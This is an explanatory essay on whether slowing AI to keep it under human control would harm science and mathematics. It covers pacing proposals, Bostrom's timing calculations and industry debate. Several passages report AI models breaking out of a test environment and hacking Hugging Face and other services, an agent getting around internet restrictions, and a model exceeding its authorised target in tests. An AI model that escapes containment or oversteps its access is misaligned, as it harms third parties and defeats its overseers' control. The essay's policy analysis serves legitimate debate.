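# Would slowing AI to keep it under human control harm science and mathematics?

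## What the question is, and what slowing AI could mean

Slowing artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that companies build more capable systems more slowly, so that people have time to make the systems safe and keep the power to stop them. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for international cooperation to do this. The proposal matters to science because the newest general-purpose models now prove major theorems and speed up parts of laboratory research. People disagree about how much a slowdown would hold back that work, and about whether the added safety would be worth it.

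A model called Astra illustrated the conflict in August 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had used an unreleased version of it to solve ten open mathematical problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. Two and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had temporarily slowed its work on more powerful models. The company cited early evidence that Astra might have reached the level of hacking skill that its safety rules class as critical. It also cited an incident in July, in which OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and, according to Fortune (2026), hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and four other services. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026),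 who heads the rival company Anthropic, stressed that nobody had asked for these attacks and described the targets as unrelated to the models' task.

It is hard to build a model that is good at mathematics but not at hacking, because a model that can work through a long problem, try many approaches and drop the ones that fail can use the same persistence to prove a theorem or break into a secured network. But a more skilled model can also behave better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement in one kind of behaviour, but it is little evidence of what a still stronger model would do in a situation its developers had not thought to test.

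### Control, alignment and self-improvement

Most proposals to slow AI aim for stability and control, which here means that people can correct or stop AI systems and that institutions can adapt to them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down systems that act against their wishes. Institutions can fall behind well before that, even if no AI system misbehaves. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Few legislatures pass and enforce a major law in much less than four years.

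Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A common failure is reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. People seldom need to stop a well-aligned system, and control lets them stop a system if its alignment fails. OpenAI's *Hello World* calls for systems that follow human intent, stay controllable and are open to audit.

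Much of the present worry concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to build more capable models, which then do the same. A better model speeds up research on its successor, so people have less time to examine each model before the next one appears. RSI is a matter of degree. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes the two ends of the range. At one end, AI writes code for filtering data, which companies have had it do for years. At the other end, models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full RSI".

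No model can do that yet, but companies have moved well beyond the mundane end. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These workdays measure effort, much of which may go to routine jobs. A more direct measure is the evaluation group METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind*, expects the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement and calls for extreme caution.

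### Three speeds

"Slowing AI" can refer to how fast capabilities improve, how fast companies release new models, or how widely researchers use existing models. These would affect working scientists very differently, but reports often don't distinguish between them. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, presented Amodei's September essay as a call for companies to slow their "rollout" of powerful tools, but Amodei asked them to slow the improvement of capabilities.

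A company can hold back a release while its AI keeps improving. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, reported a broad range of new results from a model the company had not released. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most intensive mode. Mathematicians outside OpenAI could read the results but could not give the model their own problems.

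Work on AI capabilities can also slow while everyone else carries on as before. During the August slowdown, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. It continued work on its customer products, so a biologist who relied on ChatGPT that month had no reason to notice the slowdown.

The spread of AI through research faces its own obstacles. A new drug, for example, still has to get through clinical trials, regulators, insurers and hospitals, and a better model does not remove those steps by itself. Governments could ease these obstacles while tightening the rules on new models. Ojha explains in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei wants both stricter review of frontier models (the most capable in existence, released or not) and faster review of AI-enabled science.

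The three speeds affect one another over time. If capabilities stop improving for long enough, companies run out of better models to release. Emergency measures can also extend to use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that when an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, the company paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

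### How science could lose

A scientific result can arrive late, never arrive, or arrive in a form that people cannot check or understand. Slowing AI mainly risks making results late. The harm from delay consists of the benefits that arrive late or never because someone slowed AI, and its severity depends on what those benefits are. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so for him a late cure was no better than none. If a theorem in number theory appears in 2029 instead of 2027, nobody dies, although other mathematicians may have to wait to build on it.

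*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives an example of caution delaying medicine. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes about 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. The ban can't be blamed for all those deaths, since nobody knows whether the vaccines would have worked. Grace also describes a delay that caution did not cause. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed some 300,000 Americans a year. An estimate of the harm from slowing AI must therefore account for whether anyone would have put the faster AI's results to use.

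Both sides of the dispute fear that some results will never come. A permanent ban on some class of systems would rule out whatever only those systems could discover, and Grace accepts that a halt "until safe" might be permanent for systems that cannot be made safe. But a loss of control bad enough to end human research would prevent every later discovery.

Haste is more likely than delay to produce results that people cannot check. Mathematics has a partial remedy in the formal proof, which is written so that a computer program such as Lean can verify every step. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many, but not all, of its October proofs and promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. The workshops are needed because a Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true but may not show readers why, or which of its ideas would work elsewhere. Laboratory science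 has nothing like Lean. If models propose mechanisms and compounds faster than people can run experiments, untested claims accumulate, so a slower supply would do less harm there than the word "delay" suggests.

### Kinds of slowdown, from mildest to strictest

The mildest way to slow AI is to delay the release of new models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's plans. Scientists can still use every model already on the market, and the company's own staff can use the new one for research. The delay hurts outside scientists whose problems need the newest model.

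Another option is a waiting period, a set time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and Amodei proposes that the law start at 60 to 90 days. The wait does not restrict use of the model in mathematics, medicine or physics, or for safety and security work. Waits of 14 days would add very little delay. Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, assumes six more generations of models before the point of no return and calculates that the waits would total 84 days.

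*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a much longer version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist AI research. The public would then often get a model before the company's own AI researchers could use it in their work, which would suit scientists outside the companies.

A cap on the computing power that goes into AI research is stricter, because it also limits what human researchers can do. AI Futures Project suggests that frontier companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research, most of it published, leaving 5% for making models more capable. University scientists are outside customers, so the cap would protect their access and might make it cheaper. But mathematics that a company does in-house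 is neither a customer's work nor safety research, so it would have to compete for the last 5%.

A government could instead ban only recursive self-improvement. In the strictest form that AI Futures Project considers, no AI could take part in AI research. People would keep building better models themselves, and every other science could use AI as before. The line would be hard to draw, because AI already helps make the arithmetic on computer chips more efficient, and a new result of that sort is both mathematics and AI research. *Full* self-improvement is an easier target, and some researchers would avoid it without a ban. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues for systems built to do AI research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, on the ground that this would be both faster and safer.

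The strictest option is a full pause, which would halt the development of more capable AI for a fixed time or until developers meet a safety condition. Scientists would still have all their current models. AI Futures Project would enforce the pause by making companies devote all their computing to outside customers, so existing models would stay in service and engineers could still make them cheaper to run. Scientists would forgo any result that needs a model better than today's.

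The order is rough, since a long waiting period can slow AI more than a loose cap on computing. In AI Futures Project's modelling, the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the group's computing shares while models are weaker, and slower progress once they are stronger. The strictest measure is also not the hardest to carry out. The group would start with a temporary pause because it is simple to enforce, then move to finer rules once auditors were ready.

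### The 2023 letter and what has changed

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that existing systems could stay on the market, a narrower request than many of its critics supposed. No company paused, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter,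 told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. This is a fair objection to a pause for technical research. But the institute mainly hoped that competing companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed safely, which they could have done whatever the models were like.

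Since then models have become agents that can carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Developers can now study real misconduct, such as the July break-in, so extra time would be more useful than it would have been in 2023. But slowing AI would also hold back more research now. A six-month halt in 2023 would have taken little from research mathematics, because GPT-4 was not settling decades-old problems.

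People have answered this changed question in four ways. Some would go fast, because they believe stronger models could save lives and make discoveries that would be lost through delay. Others would pace AI so that capabilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up. They include Amodei and the more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies who signed an open letter in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects an outright pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A third group, which includes Häggström, would stop building stronger general models until someone can show that they are safe. A fourth would redirect money and talent from increasingly autonomous systems to scientific tools that leave people in charge.

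## The case for speed: delay costs lives and discoveries

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from that figure and works out when people alive today should want advanced AI to arrive. Many people alive today will die of conditions that better science could treat. If advanced AI would bring those treatments sooner, each month of delay would mean the deaths of people they could have saved, even though nobody can identify those people.

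The number of deaths a delay would cause depends on what AI would do for medicine. About 5.1 million people die each month, but a month's delay would cause that many deaths only if AI would end death on the day it arrived. If the first treatments prevented one death in a hundred, the delay would cause about 51,000.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that better AI would bring earlier treatment. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. He places his hopes in superintelligence itself, which he thinks could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. A slowdown today would harm the patients who might benefit from superintelligence only if it also delayed superintelligence.

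Discoveries outside medicine hardly matter to this argument, because in Bostrom's calculations a delay in proving a theorem could count only as a small loss in quality of life.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who will die without the operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that opponents of superintelligence often make, because anyone can stay safe from roulette by refusing to play. The patient has to ask how dangerous the operation is and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available later.

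### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

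A launch might also kill everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

which is the same as

risk of catastrophe < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If the risk of death were 97%, people would have a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. That averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they can already expect.

This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, so that each year counted double, it would be 67%. If superintelligence added a single year, the limit would be about 2%, which may be the most relevant figure for a model that finds some good cancer drugs but no treatment for ageing.

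### Adding the option to wait

In practice people can also launch later. While they wait, safety researchers lower the risk of catastrophe and other people die of ordinary causes. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch (1 divided by 40) and 0.07% a year after a successful one. He also assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. The delay that gives people the longest average life is then

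t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (0.025 + r) / 0.0243 ],

where t is the delay in years, p is the risk if the launch happened today, and 0.0243 is the difference between the two death rates. The rate of safety progress, r, equals −ln(1 − g), where g is the fraction of the risk that a year's work removes. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105, the number in brackets is 1.07, and the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50% and the same rate of decline, the best delay is 9.4 years.

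Faster safety progress can justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 20 months if researchers remove nine-tenths of the risk each year, because most of it is soon gone. If they remove only a hundredth each year, the best delay is zero, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. So someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless has a reason to launch at once, unless the risk is extremely high. At a starting risk of 80% and the same slow progress, the formula gives a wait of 14 years.

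Under this formula, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it improves safety enough to make up for that year's deaths, since anyone who dies before a successful launch misses its benefits. If the current risk is 20%, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

For short delays, though, Bostrom's death rate is too high. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. His figure is higher because he gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas most deaths come in old age. At the real rate, a year's delay at a 20% risk would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by roughly half a percentage point. Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods might add up to 84 days. If they postponed superintelligence by all 84, about 14 million people would die in the meantime, but the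 delay would still raise average life expectancy if it lowered the risk by an eighth of a percentage point.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom next assumes that people value benefits less the longer they must wait for them, using a discount rate of 3% a year. This makes waiting more attractive, because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future while the danger of the launch is immediate. The best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it starts at 50%.

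Discounting future years also lowers the 97% figure. At 3% a year, the 40 years that people can expect now are worth about 18 present years, and the 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls to 44%.

The case for haste is stronger if life would be better after the launch. If each year after it were twice as good as a year now, the best delay would drop to zero for a starting risk of 20% and to 6.7 years for a starting risk of 50%. The effect soon levels off, because a better life afterwards also makes it more important to survive the launch. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk should still wait 3.6 years.

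Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though it would leave them with the same number of years on average. Bostrom accounts for this by counting each extra year somewhat less than the one before, at a rate from health economics. This again lengthens the best delays.

The table shows the best delay as these considerations are added one at a time, with the risk falling by a tenth each year.

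| What the calculation includes | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths and safety progress | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also life twice as good after the launch | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Also typical caution about risk | About 1 year | About 8 years |

Finally, Bostrom argues that extra concern for the worse off shortens the best delay before launch, though he gives no single figure for this. People who are poor, old or ill have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them cannot wait for a safer one.

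These results support haste less than it might seem from the 97% figure. Bostrom finds that very long waits are worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses steadily but slowly. But a delay of several years, which he counts as modest, would be a far bigger slowdown than any AI company has yet tried.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today. Since nobody can, Bostrom divides the wait into the time until a system is ready to launch and any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety work to go best just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help with the work. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for about another year. It then returns to its pace from before the system existed for several years, and after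 that becomes very slow.

He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before using it widely. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years. If people could also choose how fast to approach the capability, speeding up would often be best, because safety work would reach its productive period sooner.

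Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. He imagines researchers running a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, with dangerous systems more likely to fail. In this model, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge act on the results.

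The advice depends on two assumptions that nobody has been able to test. One is that researchers will make a burst of progress once they have the real system. The other is that they can contain the system while they study it, because Bostrom's model allows an AI catastrophe only at launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment before OpenAI had released them. If a superintelligent system could do the same, the rapid development before the pause would carry much of the risk that the pause is supposed to remove.

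The pause also needs a company that is far enough ahead to stop. In the simplest kind of pause, the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom notes that any lead is now only a few months and that it isn't clear who has it. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Under this plan, research would benefit from rapid progress for years. Scientists would then face their longest wait, because a company would keep the most useful scientific tool ever built in its laboratory before giving most researchers access.

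### Why counting future people changes the answer

All these results rest on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The view has some appeal because a child who is never conceived isn't deprived of anything, whereas a patient who dies before a cure arrives loses years they wanted. On this view, human extinction is terrible because everyone alive at the time dies, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

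Bostrom made his name partly by exploring the opposite view. *Astronomical Waste*, a paper by Bostrom (2003), counts everyone who might ever live. If humanity eventually settles the surrounding galaxies, he estimates, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. That looks like an overwhelming case for speed, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Extinction would forfeit the whole future, and a delay would forfeit a tiny part of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.)

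The two papers thus differ greatly in how much delay they would accept for a given gain in safety. In the 2026 model, if the risk is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. In the 2003 paper, a reduction of one percentage point is worth millions of years of delay. The difference comes from what people lose by waiting. The beneficiaries in the 2026 model are alive now and die at a rate of 2.5% a year, so the value of a successful launch shrinks quickly. Those in the 2003 paper are mostly unborn, and the stars that would support them will last a very long time.

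Bostrom's newer result is consistent with his earlier reasoning. At the end of his 2003 paper, he already said that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed and weigh the danger of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe that wipes out humanity. In the 2026 paper, he works out that case in detail and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Even a little concern for future people changes the result. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a delay of eight months maximises the expected lifespan of people alive today, and the risk at launch is about 19%. If those people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Their expected lifespan would still be about 1,000 years.

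Applying the person-affecting view to the past is also uncomfortable, because most of us are probably glad that people in 1900 never faced the same choice. If they had faced it and reasoned the same way, they would have accepted a large risk that nobody alive today would ever be born.

### Would people accept the bargain?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but says Bostrom's 2026 paper shocked him. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to show this, but it is hard to imagine voters approving a risk of 97%, or even 20%, in a referendum.

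Bostrom's allowance for caution answers only a small part of this objection. He measures caution on a scale where 0 means that every extra year is worth as much as the last, and uses a value of 0.26. Applied directly to lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, that value lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93%. To refuse any risk above 20%, a person would need a value of about 0.94. People who would refuse such a risk may be much more cautious than the studies suggest, or they may care about things that the calculation leaves out.

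The calculation also treats some very different outcomes as equal. Bostrom notes that the "risk" can mean either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the launch would pass the test, though hardly anyone would call that an improvement. A defender of the model could add a rule against sacrificing most people for the rest, but then average life expectancy alone would no longer determine whether to launch.

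Besides a long life for themselves, many people want their grandchildren to grow up, and Bostrom accepts that this could lead an old person to favour a later launch. But young people want to save their parents and grandparents, so he thinks the two kinds of concern roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people alive now. He also cares about future generations, and the model gives that concern no weight. Bostrom grants in a footnote that existing people may have such preferences. He has also replied to critics that the person-affecting view needn't be anyone's whole ethics, and that governments already put present citizens far ahead of people in the distant future. Most government budgets do, but spending more on today's citizens is very different from accepting a large chance of extinction on their behalf.

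Häggström's most practical objection is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent before a risky operation. Here the patient is everyone on Earth, and Häggström thinks at least a solid majority should agree first. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A supporter of speed could reply that nobody asked the dying whether they would accept a delay. That is a fair point about a long ban, but it doesn't give a few companies the right to decide for everyone else.

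Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a way to avoid responsibility. He argues that readers will take the paper as a case for rushing ahead, and that if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only exploring what one ethical view implies. Bostrom does state the restriction openly, and the paper's subtitle refers to "Existing People". But he also says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, and a hurried politician is likely to remember that line. The accusation is about how people will use the paper and doesn't show that any of the calculations are wrong.

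Another weakness of the argument is that people might live much longer even without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, whether or not AI helped to find it, could justify a much later launch. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face in ten. He leaves this possibility out of his main calculations and treats it as a variation. Anyone who expects existing AI to transform medicine should therefore be less worried about delaying its successors.

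### Who gains and who bears the risk

The best launch date also differs from one person to another. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's basic formula, a person who expects to live another five years should want an immediate launch, since the disease will probably kill them before the risk falls far. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Both would face the same danger at launch, so an early date chosen for the old would expose the young to a risk they would be better off postponing.

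Bostrom thinks that fairness favours the old and ill in this conflict. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the badly off, and someone who will soon die is clearly badly off. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. He therefore argues that concern for the worst off is a reason to launch earlier than the other calculations imply.

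The best delay would be much longer if years of life beyond about 70 added little value, because the interests of the young would then count for more. One could argue for this view on the grounds that people of 80 have already had their share of life, while a child has not. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem less valuable now mainly because they so often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They evidently valued the time they had left, even in poor health.

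In his argument about fairness, Bostrom assumes that the people with the strongest claim to the treatment would get it. His model assigns everyone the same 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. He acknowledges that the leading country and the people who built the system might gain more than others, but sets that problem aside. If a treatment for ageing reached rich countries decades before poor ones, many of the people whose poverty counted in favour of haste would bear the risk and die before they could benefit.

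### The business case against a coordinated slowdown

Company leaders who oppose a slowdown mostly say that companies can make AI safe without agreeing to slow down together, and few argue about life expectancy. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made this case on X on 15 September 2026, a few days after Amodei proposed his plan. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that customers won't want AI agents that fail to do what they ask, so companies have a strong incentive to improve alignment. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds that he pointed to the "significant liability" companies face if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same. On 26 September, The Express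 Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he still thought companies could pause by themselves if they had safety concerns.

Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company Nvidia, went further at a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post. He agreed that a company should pause if it finds a product is unsafe. Otherwise, he said, companies should "run as fast as they can", and he called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

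Customers punish some failures, and an agent that deletes the wrong files or buys the wrong plane ticket will soon lose users. But customers have much less influence over harm to other people, or over what happens inside a company before it releases a model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, Hugging Face was not acting as a customer. Victims can sue in some of these cases, but a court can order compensation only after the harm has happened, and no court could compensate anyone for a permanent loss of human control over AI.

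The delay of Muse shows that one company can hold back a product when it has doubts, but not that a company would stop improving its most capable models while its rivals carried on. A coordinated slowdown is meant to address that second situation.

Zuckerberg's position partly overlaps with that of the supporters of pacing. He urged companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's proposed cap on computing has much the same aim, but would be legally binding.

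People who argue against a slowdown have money at stake. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, describes Zuckerberg as trying to stop anyone from holding Meta back while it catches up with competitors. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need to grow. Companies that call for pacing have interests too, because holding everyone to the same speed could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from companies behind them. These motives are a reason to look for evidence beyond what executives say, but they don't show who is right.

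Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, also opposed pacing in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), published in Time on 28 September. His company earns money by helping other businesses use AI. A month later he told investors that AI agents were the most significant opportunity in business technology since digitisation, as *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reported. Cognizant had more than 8,500 AI projects under way with clients, and Kumar expected the new work to be worth billions of dollars. He doesn't oppose every restraint on AI, however. *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (Time, 2026) presents him as wanting to tax the use of AI and have it add to human labour, not replace it.

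A business like Cognizant could grow for some time on existing models. Amodei made a similar point about the whole economy at the conference where Huang spoke, saying that companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If the same is true of medicine, hospitals and laboratories could save many of the lives that AI could save in the next few years by making better use of current models. That would weaken the short-term case for speed, though better use of current models wouldn't help patients who need a discovery those models can't produce.

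Supporters of pacing accept that it would have drawbacks. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs" and that AI progress should be slower than it could be. He still expects progress to remain rapid, and thinks pacing will be "well worth this cost".

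## The case for pacing: a slower frontier that keeps most of the benefits

Supporters of pacing share many hopes with people who want to go fast. Amodei, who made the best-known case for pacing in September 2026, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated half a century ago. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that they have time to align and protect each one and outsiders have time to check the work. Companies would keep training models, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

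If he is right, science would still get most of the benefits of faster AI, but later. The harm to science would then depend on the length of the delay, and whether the delay is justified would depend on how people use the extra time.

### Why time is worth more than it was in 2023

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, and compares alignment research on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can observe these failures directly and test training methods meant to prevent them.

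He also thinks the danger has grown. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, which he attributes mainly to models helping to build their successors. The July attack on Hugging Face alarmed him too, and he wants every frontier company to act as if its own models had carried it out. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

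Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies spent the time on alignment, but he offers no calculation for this. He adds that the public should have a say in how society uses AI, which also takes time.

Bostrom would often hurry towards superintelligence and pause once it existed, whereas Amodei would slow down on the way there. Amodei's plan depends less on anyone's ability to contain a superintelligent system, but the delay starts to hurt patients and scientists sooner.

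### Evaluators, allies and rivals

The September plan has three parts, which need not happen in order. In the first part, Amodei wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether their rivals are doing the same, and these evaluators could tell them.

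Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests what such access can achieve, since outsiders could hardly have established that from the company's public releases.

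Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Finally, Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies. In his November essay, he supports both cooperating with China on safety and continuing the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The controls are meant to preserve the lead that gives American companies room to slow down.

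Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but the American lead over China may be too short for that. He says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, ABC News reported. If American companies slowed down for a year or two, they could not expect to stay ahead unless export controls or an agreement slowed China as well.

### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned part of the plan into an outline for American legislation. It has five principles:

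1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they would disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

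Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, though he is sceptical of much else in Amodei's position.

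The speed limit, the 60 to 90 day waiting period, is the most specific of the five. A company could still use its new model in mathematics or biology immediately. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

A different version of the rule would affect science more. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing during a waiting period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies. Mathematicians at the company would therefore have to wait too. This rule would be easier to enforce than Amodei's, because the auditor would not have to decide whether a piece of work counted as AI research.

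### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. Constantin (2026) says in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it may grow longer. The company has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

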